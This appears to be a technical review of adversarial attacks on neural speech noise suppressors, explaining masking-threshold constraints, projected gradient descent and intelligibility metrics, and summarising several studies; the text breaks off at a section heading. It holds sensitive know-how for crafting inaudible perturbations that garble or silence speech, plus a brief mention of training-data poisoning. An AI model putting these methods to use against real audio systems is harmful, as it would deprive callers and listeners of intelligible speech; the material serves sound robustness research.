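# Adversarial attacks on neural noise suppression: inaudible noise that garbles or silences speech

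## How neural noise suppressors work and how they can be attacked

A neural noise suppressor is a neural network that takes a recording of noisy speech and outputs a cleaner one. Researchers also call the task speech enhancement or speech denoising, and the networks deep noise suppression (DNS) models. These networks run in video-call software and clean audio for speech recognisers, and they may later be used in hearing aids. An adversarial attack on a noise suppressor adds a faint, specially computed signal to the input, which still sounds normal but produces the wrong output.

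Research on these attacks is recent. In *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Source Separation*, Takahashi, Inoue and Mitsufuji (2020) attacked networks that separate a song into voice and instruments. They believed theirs was the first such work on audio models that output sound instead of a label. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tried to make four open-source noise suppressors output gibberish. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) tried to make suppressors output a different sentence.

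### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns air pressure into a list of numbers called a waveform. Schwarzer and colleagues used 16,000 numbers (samples) per second, so a ten-second clip has 160,000. Noise adds to speech sample by sample. If four successive samples of speech are 30, −40, 20 and −10, and a fan contributes 1, 3, −4 and 2, the microphone records 31, −37, 16 and −8.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the energy of the speech with the energy of the noise, where energy is the sum of the squared samples. Here the speech has energy 3,000 and the fan 30. Engineers put the ratio on a logarithmic scale, in decibels (dB):

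SNR = 10 log₁₀(3,000 / 30) = 20 dB

Halving the fan's amplitude cuts its energy to a quarter and raises the SNR by 6 dB. At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal energy, and below 0 dB the noise is stronger. At 70 dB, the quietest background Schwarzer and colleagues tried, the speech has ten million times the energy of the noise, so there is effectively no noise.

That figure is the background SNR. Attack papers also report a perturbation SNR, which compares the energy of the whole recording, including the fan noise, with that of the signal the attacker adds. If the attacker adds 1, −1, 1 and 0 to the four recorded samples, the perturbation has energy 3 and the recording has energy 2,650, so the perturbation SNR is about 29.5 dB. A higher value means the attack is quieter relative to the recording, but whether anyone can hear it also depends on the timing and pitch of the added sound.

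Pitch is hard to see in a waveform. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) brings it out by cutting the waveform into short overlapping frames and measuring how much of each frequency every frame contains. Xie and Tan (2025), in *A Survey of Deep Learning for Complex Speech Spectrograms*, write it as

Y(l, k) = Σₘ y(lH + m) · w(m) · exp(−j2πmk/M), with m running from 0 to M − 1

Here l numbers the frames, k numbers the frequency bins, M is the frame length, H is the step from one frame to the next, and w is a window that weights the samples within a frame. Schwarzer and colleagues set M to 512 and H to 256, so each frame covers 32 milliseconds and the bins lie about 31 Hz apart. The result is a grid called the spectrogram. Each cell holds a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of that frequency and whose phase is its position in its cycle. An inverse transform turns the spectrogram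 back into a waveform.

### What a suppressor does

Schwarzer and colleagues describe the input to a suppressor as

x = r ∗ (y + b)

where y is the clean speech, b the background noise and r the room impulse response, a recording or simulation of how the room echoes a click. The sign ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces every sample with a scaled copy of that echo and adds up the copies. Without a room the formula shrinks to x = y + b. The suppressor is a function f, and its output f(x) should come close to y. In practice not every suppressor aims at exactly that. Of the four that Schwarzer and colleagues attacked, only one, Demucs, removes echo as well as noise, and the other three aim at r ∗ y.

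Developers make training data by mixing recorded noise into clean speech, then adjust the network until its output is close to the original clean speech. Défossez, Synnaeve and Adi (2020), in *Real Time Speech Enhancement in the Waveform Domain*, trained Demucs this way, penalising the absolute difference between the output and the clean waveform. They then tested a speech recogniser on read speech mixed with noise of equal energy. The recogniser got 12.0% of the words wrong on the raw mixture and 6.9% after Demucs had processed it.

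Noise suppression does not always help people understand speech. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 listeners transcribed noisy recordings and the output of five suppressors. They got 85.6% of the words right in the untreated recordings and between 69.0% and 81.2% after suppression. A fair test of an attack therefore compares the attacked output with the suppressor's normal output, which may be mediocre.

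### Three designs

Demucs takes in a waveform and produces a waveform. A stack of layers condenses the samples into a shorter representation, a recurrent layer tracks how it changes over time, and a second stack expands it back into samples. The live version works on 40-millisecond frames, and its smaller variant takes about 0.6 seconds to process each second of sound on a quad-core processor. In this design, only what the network has learned ties the output to the input. The same is true of networks that map one spectrogram directly onto another.

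A mask-based suppressor is more constrained. Its network reads the noisy spectrogram and outputs a mask with one number for every cell, and the program multiplies the spectrogram by the mask, cell by cell. A 0 silences the cell, a 1 leaves it unchanged, and a complex number can also shift its phase. Masking is still the dominant approach to denoising, according to *EDNet* (2025), which presents a suppressor that combines masking with mapping. Schwarzer and colleagues classify three of their four targets, FullSubNet+, FRCRN and MP-SENet, as mask models.

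A mask can only rescale the sound already in the input. Makarov and colleagues built a mask model for their experiments and capped the mask's real and imaginary parts at 2, so no cell can grow by more than a factor of about 2.8, or 9 dB. It should therefore be harder to make a mask model output a new sentence than to make a direct model do so. Experiments would have to show how much harder, but the difference may be small, since Takahashi and colleagues suspected, from the way separation networks fail under attack, that direct networks learn something like a mask internally.

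Generative suppressors work on a different principle. They learn what clean speech is like and then draw a plausible clean signal that fits the noisy recording. The best-known kind is the diffusion model, and the one attacked in this literature is SGMSE+, from Richter, Welker and colleagues (2022), in *Speech Enhancement and Dereverberation with Diffusion-based Generative Models*. In training, a clean spectrogram drifts step by step towards its noisy version while random noise piles up on top. At time t the average position is

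e^(−γt) · clean + (1 − e^(−γt)) · noisy

with γ setting the speed of the drift. The network learns which direction leads back. In use, the program starts from the noisy recording plus a fresh dose of random noise and takes about 30 steps in that direction, with more random numbers entering along the way. The same recording therefore gives a slightly different output on every run, which is awkward for an attacker who has tuned a perturbation to one particular run.

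Generative models can also add false sounds without any attacker. Richter and colleagues noticed breathing and speech-like sounds where nobody had spoken, mostly when the input was very noisy. Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, saw the same tendency at background SNRs below about −7 dB. They add that non-generative suppressors already run on many consumer devices, whereas most generative ones are very large and many need repeated passes. SGMSE+ took 1.77 seconds to process each second of sound on a graphics card. Results against Demucs or mask models are therefore more directly relevant to current products than results against diffusion models.

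### What counts as an attack

Write δ for the signal the attacker adds. Schwarzer and colleagues call δ an adversarial perturbation for the input x if it meets two conditions:

- x + δ sounds identical to x
- the output f(x + δ) is undesirable

Without the first condition, any loud noise would qualify. To apply this condition in a computation, experimenters define a set D(x) of permitted perturbations, usually those below a masking threshold, the level below which a louder sound nearby hides a fainter one. The threshold comes from a model of hearing, so membership in D(x) is evidence that people will not notice δ, but only a listening test can confirm it.

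In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to damage the output in any way possible. They pick a measure L of how far the output is from the clean speech y, and look for the δ in D(x) that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an output y′, such as silence or a different sentence, and makes L(f(x + δ), y′) as small as possible. Replacing a sentence should be harder than garbling it, because many garbled outputs would satisfy an untargeted attacker but very few sounds pass for a given sentence. In an over-the-air attack, targeted or not, δ travels through the room with the other sounds, and the microphone picks up r ∗ (y + b + δ).

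The search for δ usually relies on gradients. A gradient lists, for every one of the 160,000 samples, how L would change if that sample went up slightly. Computing it exactly requires the model's weights, and so the attacker's access matters a great deal. Takahashi and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Access | What the attacker knows | How the attacker gets gradients |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and weights | Directly from the target model |
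| Grey-box | Architecture only | From another model of the same architecture |
| Black-box | Neither | From a substitute model of some other kind |

Anyone who downloads an open-source suppressor has white-box access to it. Compiled software usually doesn't expose gradients, so grey-box and black-box attackers who target it depend on transfer, where a perturbation computed on one model also works on another.

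All of this applies to a finished model trained on unaltered data. Poisoning the training data is a separate threat. In *Ouroboros*, Zhou, Huang and Yan (2026) altered a tenth of a training set so that the resulting suppressor outputs silence whenever it receives clean speech. The attacker adds nothing to the sound when the suppressor is in use.

### A whole signal instead of a label

Most work on adversarial examples concerns classifiers. A classifier of spoken commands takes in thousands of audio samples and outputs one label from a short list, so an attacker only has to alter the input enough to change that label. A suppressor's output is as long as its input, and to make a ten-second sentence unintelligible, the attacker has to damage most of the words in it. Takahashi and colleagues therefore treated it as an open question whether adversarial examples existed for such models.

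Attacking a classifier normally involves a correct label, but Takahashi and colleagues needed no reference. They maximised the distance between the model's output for the altered recording, f(x + δ), and its ordinary output, f(x), which anyone with the model and a recording can do.

The drawback is that "distance" now needs a definition, and the obvious choice, mean squared error, is a poor one. It averages the squared differences between samples. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that delaying a recording by a few milliseconds can produce a very large mean squared error while leaving every word intact. When they used it for untargeted attacks, the model often just left the background noise in, which made the error large but didn't remove the speech.

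### Why one might expect the attack to fail

Schwarzer and colleagues report results that go against another reason for doubting the attack, which they raise themselves and which is specific to noise suppressors. A suppressor is built to remove added noise, and the perturbation δ is added noise, so the input y + b + δ is speech with a slightly different background. A network that can remove traffic and keyboard sounds would be expected to have no trouble with something too faint to hear.

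The objection is weak because training only lowers the average error over the mixtures that the developers assembled. Shetu and colleagues, for instance, used about 1,000 hours of mixtures per dataset. Richter and colleagues call it nearly impossible to cover all acoustic conditions this way, and they had ordinary conditions in mind. An attacker searches all the permitted signals for the δ that does the most harm, and a low average error is very little evidence of how the suppressor will handle that one. Good performance on ordinary noise is therefore no evidence against a harmful δ below the threshold of hearing, though this doesn't prove that one exists.

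### Two scores for intelligibility

Most of the experiments report Short-Time Objective Intelligibility (STOI), a computed score that compares speech with a clean reference. The program drops the silent frames, splits both signals into 15 frequency bands, and tracks how the strength of each band changes over short segments. It then evens out differences in level, correlates the two signals for each band and segment, and averages the correlations, as *End-to-End Waveform Utterance Enhancement for Direct Evaluation Metrics Optimization* (2017) describes. The score normally lies between 0 and 1, but it can be negative because it is an average of correlations. Schwarzer and colleagues mostly report the change in STOI, which is the output's score minus the input's. Without an attack, their suppressors raised STOI by about 0.04 on average.

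STOI broadly tracks how well people understand speech. López-Espejo and Jensen (2026), in *An Objective Intelligibility Metric Evaluation on Spanish Speech*, tested it against 26 listeners and found a correlation of 0.94 with the share of words they recognised. It did much worse at ranking suppressors at a fixed noise level. At a background SNR of 10 dB, it ranked the three conditions (no suppression and two suppressors) in the reverse of the listeners' order, although ranking only three conditions is a coarse test. In the same experiment, SGMSE+ made very noisy speech much harder to understand, while ESTOI, a close relative of STOI, generally predicted an improvement. Scores based on how energy rises and falls can evidently overrate output that has the rhythm of speech but the wrong content.

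STOI is also poor at detecting silencing. It evens out level, so a perfect copy of the speech at a thousandth of the volume would keep its score. Schwarzer and colleagues optimise their attack to lower STOI, so a low score afterwards is expected and needs support from measures that the attack did not optimise.

Word error rate (WER) is one of those. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and WER is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference. If the reference is "turn left at the next light" and the recogniser prints "turn right at next light", one substitution and one deletion in six words give a WER of 0.33. Both errors count the same, though only the substitution changes which way the driver turns. Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*, found that WER agreed least with human judgement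 of all the metrics they tested. An untargeted attack succeeds when WER against the original sentence is high, and a targeted attack succeeds when WER against the attacker's sentence is low.

The result also depends on the recogniser. On the noisy recordings where de Oliveira and colleagues' listeners got 85.6% of the words, one recogniser got 58.2% and another 95.0%. A strong recogniser can transcribe speech that people cannot follow, but it can also invent text. Whisper, which both Schwarzer's and Makarov's groups use, sometimes falls into a loop and repeats itself. A WER of 1 means as many errors as spoken words, but the number of inserted words has no limit, and de Oliveira and colleagues saw a WER of more than 21. A few such clips can badly distort an average, so some experimenters cap the value at 1.

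An explanation of the computed audibility threshold comes first, followed by computer experiments in which the attacker has full access to the model. These experiments show whether a harmful perturbation exists below that threshold, and listening tests then check whether it is both harmful and inaudible to people. Next come attempts to substitute a chosen sentence, trials on other models and utterances, and playback through simulated rooms, all of which are harder for the attacker. The exposure of real systems and the tests of countermeasures come last because both depend on how well the attacks work under those harder conditions.

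## How noise is computed to stay below the threshold of hearing

An attacker needs a computable rule for which perturbations listeners will miss. Attacks on images usually limit the change to each pixel or the total change, and an attacker could limit the change to a recording's samples in the same way. These limits work poorly for sound, because a faint hiss that is inaudible during a vowel is obvious in the pause that follows. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, therefore hid the perturbation under the recording's own sound, where it can be fairly strong without anyone hearing it.

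### Masking in frequency and in time

The threshold in quiet is the level of the faintest sound a person can hear in a silent room. It depends on pitch. The formula that Qin and colleagues use gives about 23 dB for a tone at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz and −5 dB at 3,300 Hz, close to where the ear is most sensitive. (On this scale 0 dB is a fixed reference pressure, so a negative level is still a sound.)

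In auditory masking, a louder sound, called the masker, raises the threshold of hearing for other sounds near it in pitch. A tone of 60 dB at 1,000 Hz hides a much fainter tone at 1,050 Hz but not one at 5,000 Hz. MP3 encoders use this effect to save space by calculating which parts of the music nobody would hear, then storing those parts coarsely or dropping them. An attacker uses the same calculation to find those parts and adds a signal there.

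Masking also works across time. A loud sound can hide a faint one that comes shortly after it stops, which hearing researchers call forward masking and the attack papers call post-masking. It can also hide a faint sound that comes just before it starts, which is called backward masking or pre-masking. According to *PsyAcoustX*, a paper on software for hearing experiments, forward masking probably happens because the inner ear takes a moment to recover or keeps vibrating after the loud sound ends. Backward masking is less well understood, and may have more to do with attention or with listeners confusing the two sounds.

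Forward masking lasts longer after a long masker than after a short one. *Auditory Time-Frequency Masking for Spectrally and Temporally Maximally-Compact Stimuli* reports that its very short maskers masked sounds up to 20 milliseconds later, whereas in earlier experiments, tones of 100 to 500 milliseconds masked sounds 100 milliseconds later or more. A long vowel should therefore hide more of what follows it than the click of a "t".

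### From a recording to a grid of limits

A masking model turns these effects into a number for every cell of the spectrogram. Qin and colleagues give the whole calculation, which follows the kind of model that MP3 encoders use. It starts with the level of each cell in decibels:

P(l, k) = 10 log₁₀ |X(l, k) / M|²

Here X is the spectrogram of the recording, and l, k and M are the frame, the frequency bin and the frame length, as before. A digital file doesn't determine the playback volume, so the program has to assume one. Qin and colleagues set the strongest bin to 96 dB and shift all other levels by the same amount, including those of the perturbation. Schwarzer and colleagues scale the waveform to lie between −1 and 1 and convert it to sound pressure by a fixed rule. Either way, the result holds for the assumed volume. If a listener turns the volume up, the speech and the perturbation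 get louder together, so the speech still masks the perturbation about as well. But the threshold in quiet stays the same, so noise that was hidden only by that threshold may become audible.

Next, the program identifies maskers. A bin is a masker if it is a local peak, lies above the threshold in quiet, and is the strongest bin within half a Bark on either side. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands that roughly match the ear's frequency resolution. Near 1,000 Hz one Bark is about 160 Hz wide, and the bands get wider at higher frequencies. Noisy maskers hide more than pure tones do, but Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone to keep the limits cautious.

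Each masker then produces a threshold for the bins around it:

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b + S

P is the masker's level, b is its position in Bark, and S is a loss that grows with distance from the masker. The loss is 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher frequencies, it is also 27 dB per Bark for maskers up to 40 dB, but it shrinks by 0.37 dB per Bark for each decibel above that.

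A 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, for example, lies at about 8.5 Bark. At that frequency, the masking threshold is 60 − 6.0 − 2.3, or about 51.6 dB. The threshold falls by 27 dB to 24.6 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz, but by only 19.6 dB to 32.0 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz. Sounds mask higher frequencies better than lower ones, and the difference grows as the masker gets louder. With an 80 dB masker, the threshold falls by only 12.2 dB per Bark towards higher frequencies.

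Finally, the program combines the thresholds from all maskers with the threshold in quiet, Q:

θ(l, k) = 10 log₁₀ (10^(Q/10) + Σ 10^(T/10))

The formula adds powers, so two maskers that each allow 30 dB in a bin together allow 33 dB. Repeating this for every frame gives a grid of limits, θ, with the same shape as the spectrogram. A perturbation that stays under θ in every cell should, in principle, be inaudible.

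The length of the frames affects how reliable the grid is. Qin and colleagues used frames of 2,048 samples, or 128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. In a frame that long, one limit may cover both the start of a word and the silence before it, so noise that the word is supposed to mask also plays during the silence. Schwarzer and colleagues used 32-millisecond frames, which reduce this problem.

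### From speech recognisers to noise suppressors

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, brought MP3-style thresholds into adversarial attacks. They tried to make Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribe a command of their choice. They calculated the thresholds once from the original recording and then, at every step of the attack, measured the headroom in each cell, which is the threshold minus the level of the perturbation. They let more of the gradient through in cells with more headroom, and none in cells where the perturbation exceeded the threshold by more than a chosen tolerance, λ.

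This gate made the attack harder. With speech as the carrier and 500 steps, the word error rate against the attacker's command was 0.02 without thresholds, 0.36 with a tolerance of 20 dB and 1.38 with no tolerance. The gate also didn't guarantee that the perturbation stayed hidden. The average excess over the threshold was 10.1 dB without the gate, 5.5 dB with the 20 dB tolerance and 3.1 dB with no tolerance. A closed gate stops a cell from growing but doesn't bring it back down, and a change in one cell also leaks into its neighbours.

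Qin and colleagues replaced the gate with a penalty. They attacked Lingvo, another recogniser, and minimised a sum of two terms:

(distance from the attacker's sentence) + α · (average excess over θ)

A cell below its threshold adds nothing to the second term, however close to the limit it is. The search began with a small perturbation that already fooled the recogniser, because a large one proved very hard to reduce below the thresholds afterwards. It then raised the weight α whenever the attack still worked and lowered it when the attack failed. All 1,000 attacks succeeded, but the penalty discourages noise above the thresholds without ruling it out, so some can remain where removing it would increase the total loss.

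In both studies, listeners who compared the original directly with the altered recording could still often tell them apart. When Schwarzer and colleagues turned to noise suppressors, they therefore lowered every threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter. They also tried offsets of −8 and −16 dB, and they themselves heard a crackle at −8 dB that disappeared as the limits tightened.

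Schwarzer and colleagues' other change was to add masking in time, which lets the attacker add back some noise. The models of Schönherr's and Qin's groups covered only masking between frequencies. Each threshold now also produces thresholds in the same frequency bin of nearby frames. In later frames, the threshold is multiplied by exp(−0.02t), where t is the time difference in milliseconds, up to a limit of 100 milliseconds. In earlier frames, it is multiplied by exp(−0.16t), up to a limit of 20 milliseconds. Frames start 16 milliseconds apart, so a loud sound affects six later frames but only one earlier frame. The factor is 0.73 in the next frame, 0.15 in the sixth, and 0.08 in the frame before. Where several thresholds apply to a cell, the model uses the largest.

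These numbers come from published results combined with the researchers' own listening. The rule uses the same decay after a long vowel as after a brief click, although the hearing experiments suggest that very short sounds mask noise for much less time. The rule may therefore allow too much noise after short consonants, and the 12 dB reduction has to make up for that.

### The gradient step and the projection

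Once the grid is fixed, the search for δ alternates between two operations. One makes the perturbation more harmful and the other makes it quiet enough. For an untargeted attack, Schwarzer and colleagues maximise

L(δ) = −STOI(f(x + δ), y)

where f is the suppressor, x the input and y the clean speech. Every operation from the samples of δ to the final score is differentiable, so the attacker can compute an exact gradient. The gradient step moves all samples a little in the direction that lowers STOI:

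δ ← δ + α · ∇L(δ)

In this formula α is the size of the step, not Qin's penalty weight. The step takes no account of hearing and usually pushes some cells over their limits. The projection then repairs them. Write Δ(l, k) for the spectrogram of δ, and P_δ(l, k) for its level in decibels. Each cell becomes

Δ(l, k) ← Δ(l, k) · min(1, 10^((θ(l, k) − P_δ(l, k)) / 20))

with the 12 dB reduction already in θ.

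Suppose the masking model gives 40 dB for one cell, and the offset lowers this to 28 dB. After a gradient step, the cell's value is 30 + 40i. Its magnitude is 50, or 34 dB ignoring the conversion to sound pressure, so the cell is 6 dB over its limit. The projection multiplies the value by 10^(−6/20), or about 0.50, which gives 15 + 20i, with a magnitude of 25, or 28 dB. A neighbouring cell with the same limit and a level of 20 dB keeps its value, because the formula never multiplies by more than 1.

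The multiplier is a positive real number, so it reduces the complex number's magnitude without changing its phase. The masking threshold limits only how strong the perturbation is in a cell, so the attacker can still choose how its waves line up with those of the speech. The gradient step sets this alignment, and the projection preserves it.

Repeating these two operations is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A projection should return the closest permitted signal, but Schwarzer and colleagues note that theirs may not. Neighbouring frames share samples, so the best adjustment to one cell depends on the cells around it. Their rule still yields a permitted perturbation after every step, which is enough for the attack. If the perturbation has to travel through a room first, the limit applies to the perturbation with the room's echoes included, and scaling the cells no longer enforces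 it.

The two groups that compared search methods disagree about which is best. Schwarzer and colleagues found that PGD beat both a relative of Qin's penalty method and a method that takes a single large step. Takahashi and colleagues, attacking music separation, found that a penalty method did more damage than PGD at the same noise level. But their PGD enforced a plain limit on the perturbation's size, so the comparison is weak evidence about projection onto a masking threshold. Both groups agree that one step isn't enough. In Takahashi's experiments, the single-step method lowered the quality of the separated vocals by about 0.4 dB, and making the perturbation louder barely increased the damage.

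### Why the attack lowers STOI

Mean squared error is a poor objective for an untargeted attack because a delay that no listener would notice can produce a larger error than silence. A 100 Hz tone repeats every 10 milliseconds, so a delay of 5 milliseconds inverts it. The difference between the tone and its delayed copy is then twice the tone, and the squared error is four times the tone's energy. Replacing the tone with silence gives an error equal to the tone's energy, a quarter as much.

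A shift of a few milliseconds barely changes STOI, which is also open-source and differentiable. Schwarzer and colleagues found that STOI scores matched their impression of whether the attacked speech was intelligible. They would have considered another computed score, PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), but its owners did not grant them an academic licence. The lack of a licence probably wouldn't stop a real attacker from using it.

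The choice depends on the direction of the attack. An attacker who wants a particular output can reasonably minimise squared error, because an error of zero means that the output is exactly the chosen signal. Makarov and colleagues do this. An attacker who only wants damage needs a score whose low values reliably mean damage, and STOI seems to meet that need. For targeted attacks, Schwarzer and colleagues maximised

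STOI(f(x + δ), y′) − STOI(f(x + δ), y)

with y′ as the chosen speech. This asks more of STOI than it can deliver, since a high score does not guarantee that anyone can make out the words.

Another option is to measure the damage with a neural network. DNSMOS and NISQA are networks that predict how people would rate a recording, and Whisper's word error rate can serve the same purpose. Schwarzer and colleagues used all three to check their results, but found that they worked poorly as objectives because the gradient then runs through two networks, the suppressor and the one that scores its output. The search can lower the score either by ruining the speech or by making the suppressor output a sound that the second network scores incorrectly, and in practice it did the latter.

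*Attacking UTMOS* (Huang and Toda, 2026) shows how easily a measure of this sort can be wrong. UTMOS predicts listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Starting from 30 clean recordings, Huang and Toda found changes that damaged the speech but left the UTMOS score high, using PESQ as a stand-in for human opinion. In one run on the raw waveform, the first step buried the speech in white noise and both scores fell sharply. Later steps adjusted the noise until the UTMOS score rose again while the PESQ score stayed low.

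An attacker on a noise suppressor has to worry about the opposite mistake, a low score for speech that is still fine. Huang and Toda found this much harder to produce, but their test was stricter. They wanted the sound quality to survive, whereas an attack on a suppressor has already failed if the words survive, even under noise. Schwarzer and colleagues' observation is therefore the more direct evidence against using learned scores as objectives, and *Attacking UTMOS* mainly shows that the weakness isn't limited to the scores they tried.

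### A power ratio and an energy budget

Takahashi and colleagues avoided masking thresholds altogether. They cut the recording into short windows and penalised the short-term power ratio:

C(δ) = Σₙ ‖δₙ‖ / ‖xₙ‖

Here δₙ and xₙ are the perturbation and the recording in window n, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the energy. If the recording has a strength of 100 in a loud window and 1 in a quiet one, a perturbation of strength 1 is penalised by 0.01 in the loud window and by 1 in the quiet one. The search therefore moves the perturbation out of the pauses and under the loud passages. The ratio is quick to compute and did not hinder the optimisation.

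The power ratio hid the noise surprisingly well. Listeners identified the altered clip 52.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, compared with 75.9% for a plain limit on energy that did almost equal damage to the separated vocals. But the ratio doesn't account for pitch, so a high hiss under a deep bass note counts the same as a hum that the note would mask. Music may also be an easy case, because it tends to fill more of the spectrum than a single voice, so the power ratio could well do worse on speech. When Schönherr and colleagues hid commands in both with a tolerance of 20 dB, the average excess over the threshold was 3.4 dB in music and 5.5 dB in speech.

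Makarov and colleagues took over the gate from Schönherr's attack on Kaldi, including its tolerance λ, and added a budget for the total energy of the perturbation. After every gated step they apply

δ ← δ · min(1, ε / ‖δ‖)

The gate influences where the perturbation goes, and the budget ε limits its strength. If the perturbation has a strength of 20 and ε is 10, every cell shrinks by half, audible or not.

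Makarov's gate is far from a hard limit, as the cell from the earlier example shows. Its threshold was 40 dB and the perturbation was at 34 dB. Schwarzer's projection cuts the perturbation to 28 dB. With a tolerance of 20 dB, Makarov's gate stays open until the perturbation reaches 60 dB, which is 40 times the amplitude that Schwarzer's projection leaves. The two groups calculate levels differently, so this factor is not an exact comparison between the papers, and the budget may stop the growth earlier. Even so, "psychoacoustically hidden" is a much looser condition in Makarov's experiments than in Schwarzer's.

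With the tolerance fixed at 20 dB, raising the budget from 3 to infinity made the attack on the model that outputs a spectrogram directly more successful but also louder, lowering the perturbation SNR from 32.5 to 7.7 dB. Tightening the tolerance did not reliably make the attack quieter. For the mask model, with the budget fixed at 10, tightening the tolerance from 20 dB to zero made the perturbation louder, lowering its SNR from 12.9 to 8.5 dB. The input's score on POLQA, a computed measure of sound quality, also fell.

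Schönherr and colleagues had seen a similar drop in SNR, from 21.8 to 19.4 dB. They point out that a strict gate needs more steps and that every step adds some noise. This can't fully explain Makarov's result, since those attacks all ran for the same number of steps. Whatever the cause, the tolerance is a poor guide to how audible a gated perturbation will be.

### Five limits on one utterance

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested what each part of their constraint contributes. They attacked Demucs under five limits, using a single utterance with room echo and a background SNR of 30 dB. They adjusted three of the limits until the attack did about as much damage as their full method, so that those attacks would differ mainly in how audible they were.

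| Limit on the perturbation | Masking offset | STOI change |
|---|---|---|
| The same cap on every cell | no masking | about −1.1 |
| A cap on total energy | no masking | about −1.1 |
| Frequency masking | −8.4 dB | about −1.1 |
| Frequency masking as in Qin and colleagues | 0 dB | about −1.4 |
| Frequency and temporal masking (full method) | −12 dB | about −1.1 |

All five attacks did severe damage, so the suppressor fails even without the masking model. The masking model helps by placing the noise where it is harder to hear. The two plain caps left energy at frequencies and moments where the ear readily picks it up, which made the perturbation more audible for the same damage. Qin's original thresholds, without any reduction, gave the strongest attack and the most noticeable artefacts, but this was the only attack whose damage wasn't matched to the others, so its audibility isn't directly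 comparable.

Temporal masking lets the attacker put more noise around sudden loud sounds and less everywhere else. Without it, the attacker has to raise all the frequency thresholds by 3.6 dB (from −12 to −8.4 dB), or about 50% in amplitude, to do the same damage.

The 3.6 dB figure comes from one utterance and one model, and the experimenters judged audibility themselves, though they published the samples. The full method has the lowest offset of the five, but it may not always be the strictest. Temporal masking raises the limit in some cells before the offset lowers it, so just after a loud sound the full method may allow more noise than frequency masking at −8.4 dB. It is stricter for a listener only if the model of temporal masking is right.

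## Computer experiments on making speech unintelligible

The earliest of these attacks targeted music. Takahashi and colleagues tried to degrade the vocals extracted by two networks that split a song into vocals, drums, bass and everything else. One, Open-Unmix, works on spectrograms, and the other, a music version of Demucs, works on waveforms. The songs came from MUSDB18, a public dataset that includes a separate recording of each part, so the true vocals were available for comparison.

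They measured the damage with the signal-to-distortion ratio (SDR), which compares the energy of the true vocals with the energy of the errors in the output. The perturbation was about 37 dB below the music, or about 1/5,000 of its energy. It lowered the SDR of the vocals by 5.83 dB for Demucs, which nearly quadrupled the error energy, and by 2.66 dB for Open-Unmix, which nearly doubled it.

Almost all of this damage came from the networks' response to the perturbation. When Takahashi and colleagues added the same perturbation directly to the vocals that Demucs had already separated, the SDR fell by only 0.03 dB. The attack also lowered Demucs's SDR on parts it wasn't aimed at, by 3.19 dB on the "everything else" part and 1.30 dB on the drums. The bass lost only 0.09 dB, perhaps because it shares few frequencies with a voice.

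The attacked networks either suppressed the singer or let other instruments leak into the vocals, but did not add unrelated noises. Nobody checked whether the lyrics were still intelligible, and an SDR loss of 6 dB doesn't imply that they weren't. The experiment showed that a network that outputs audio can turn a tiny change in its input into a much larger change in its output, but it left open whether this can make speech unintelligible.

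### Driving a suppressor to silence

In *Adversarial Privacy Protection on Speech Enhancement*, Dong, Yan and Wang (2022) attacked noise suppressors to protect speakers from phone apps that could secretly record, clean up and transcribe their conversations. They targeted the suppressor because it might remove any noise that a speaker added to confuse the speech recogniser.

The attack used silence as its target output, so minimising mean squared error lowered the output's volume. Formally this is a targeted attack, though its purpose is to make the words unintelligible. Random noise also worked as a target and made the output sound chaotic.

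Dong and colleagues tested two suppressors, MetricGAN+, which was then among the best available, and SEGAN, an older network that maps waveforms to waveforms. They mixed speech with noise from places such as buses, cars and a subway station, at background SNRs from −8 to 8 dB. A recogniser then transcribed the suppressors' output. The word error rate reached 89%. Complete silence would give 100%, because every word would be missing.

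The highest value, 89%, is only partly due to the attack, because the recogniser also made many mistakes on the suppressors' normal output when the background was loud. The increase over normal output is a better measure of the attack's effect. With projected gradient descent, the attack raised the word error rate by 58 percentage points for MetricGAN+ and 53 for SEGAN.

Dong and colleagues also tried an attack that minimises a sum of two terms:

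MSE(x + δ, x) + α · ‖f(x + δ) − y′‖

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second pulls the output towards the silent target y′. This attack worked on MetricGAN+ but not on SEGAN, where the search converged early. The journal version, *Adversarial Examples Protect Your Privacy on Speech Enhancement System* (Dong, Yan and Wang, 2023), attributes the failure to SEGAN's waveform-to-waveform design. That explanation is doubtful, because projected gradient descent succeeded on the same network. The cause may instead be the fixed weight α = 0.0001. If it makes the second term count for too little on SEGAN, the search can minimise the sum by leaving the recording almost unchanged.

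The word error rates are much better evidence than the "residual perturbation rate", which is the logarithm of the change in the output divided by the logarithm of the change in the input. Dong and colleagues take a rate above 1 to mean that the suppressor amplified the perturbation, and they report values up to 1.443. But this rule only holds if both changes are larger than 1. If the input changes by 0.1 and the output by 0.01, the rate is 2, although the output changed less than the input. The rate also depends on the units of the samples.

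Dong and colleagues call their perturbations almost imperceptible but ran no listening test. Schwarzer and colleagues judged them audible, based on the one sample online and the type of limit used. The backgrounds were also loud. Even at a signal-to-noise ratio of 8 dB, the noise has about a sixth of the energy of the speech, which helps mask the perturbation. A quiet room would be a harder test because it provides less masking.

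### Four suppressors in noisy and quiet conditions

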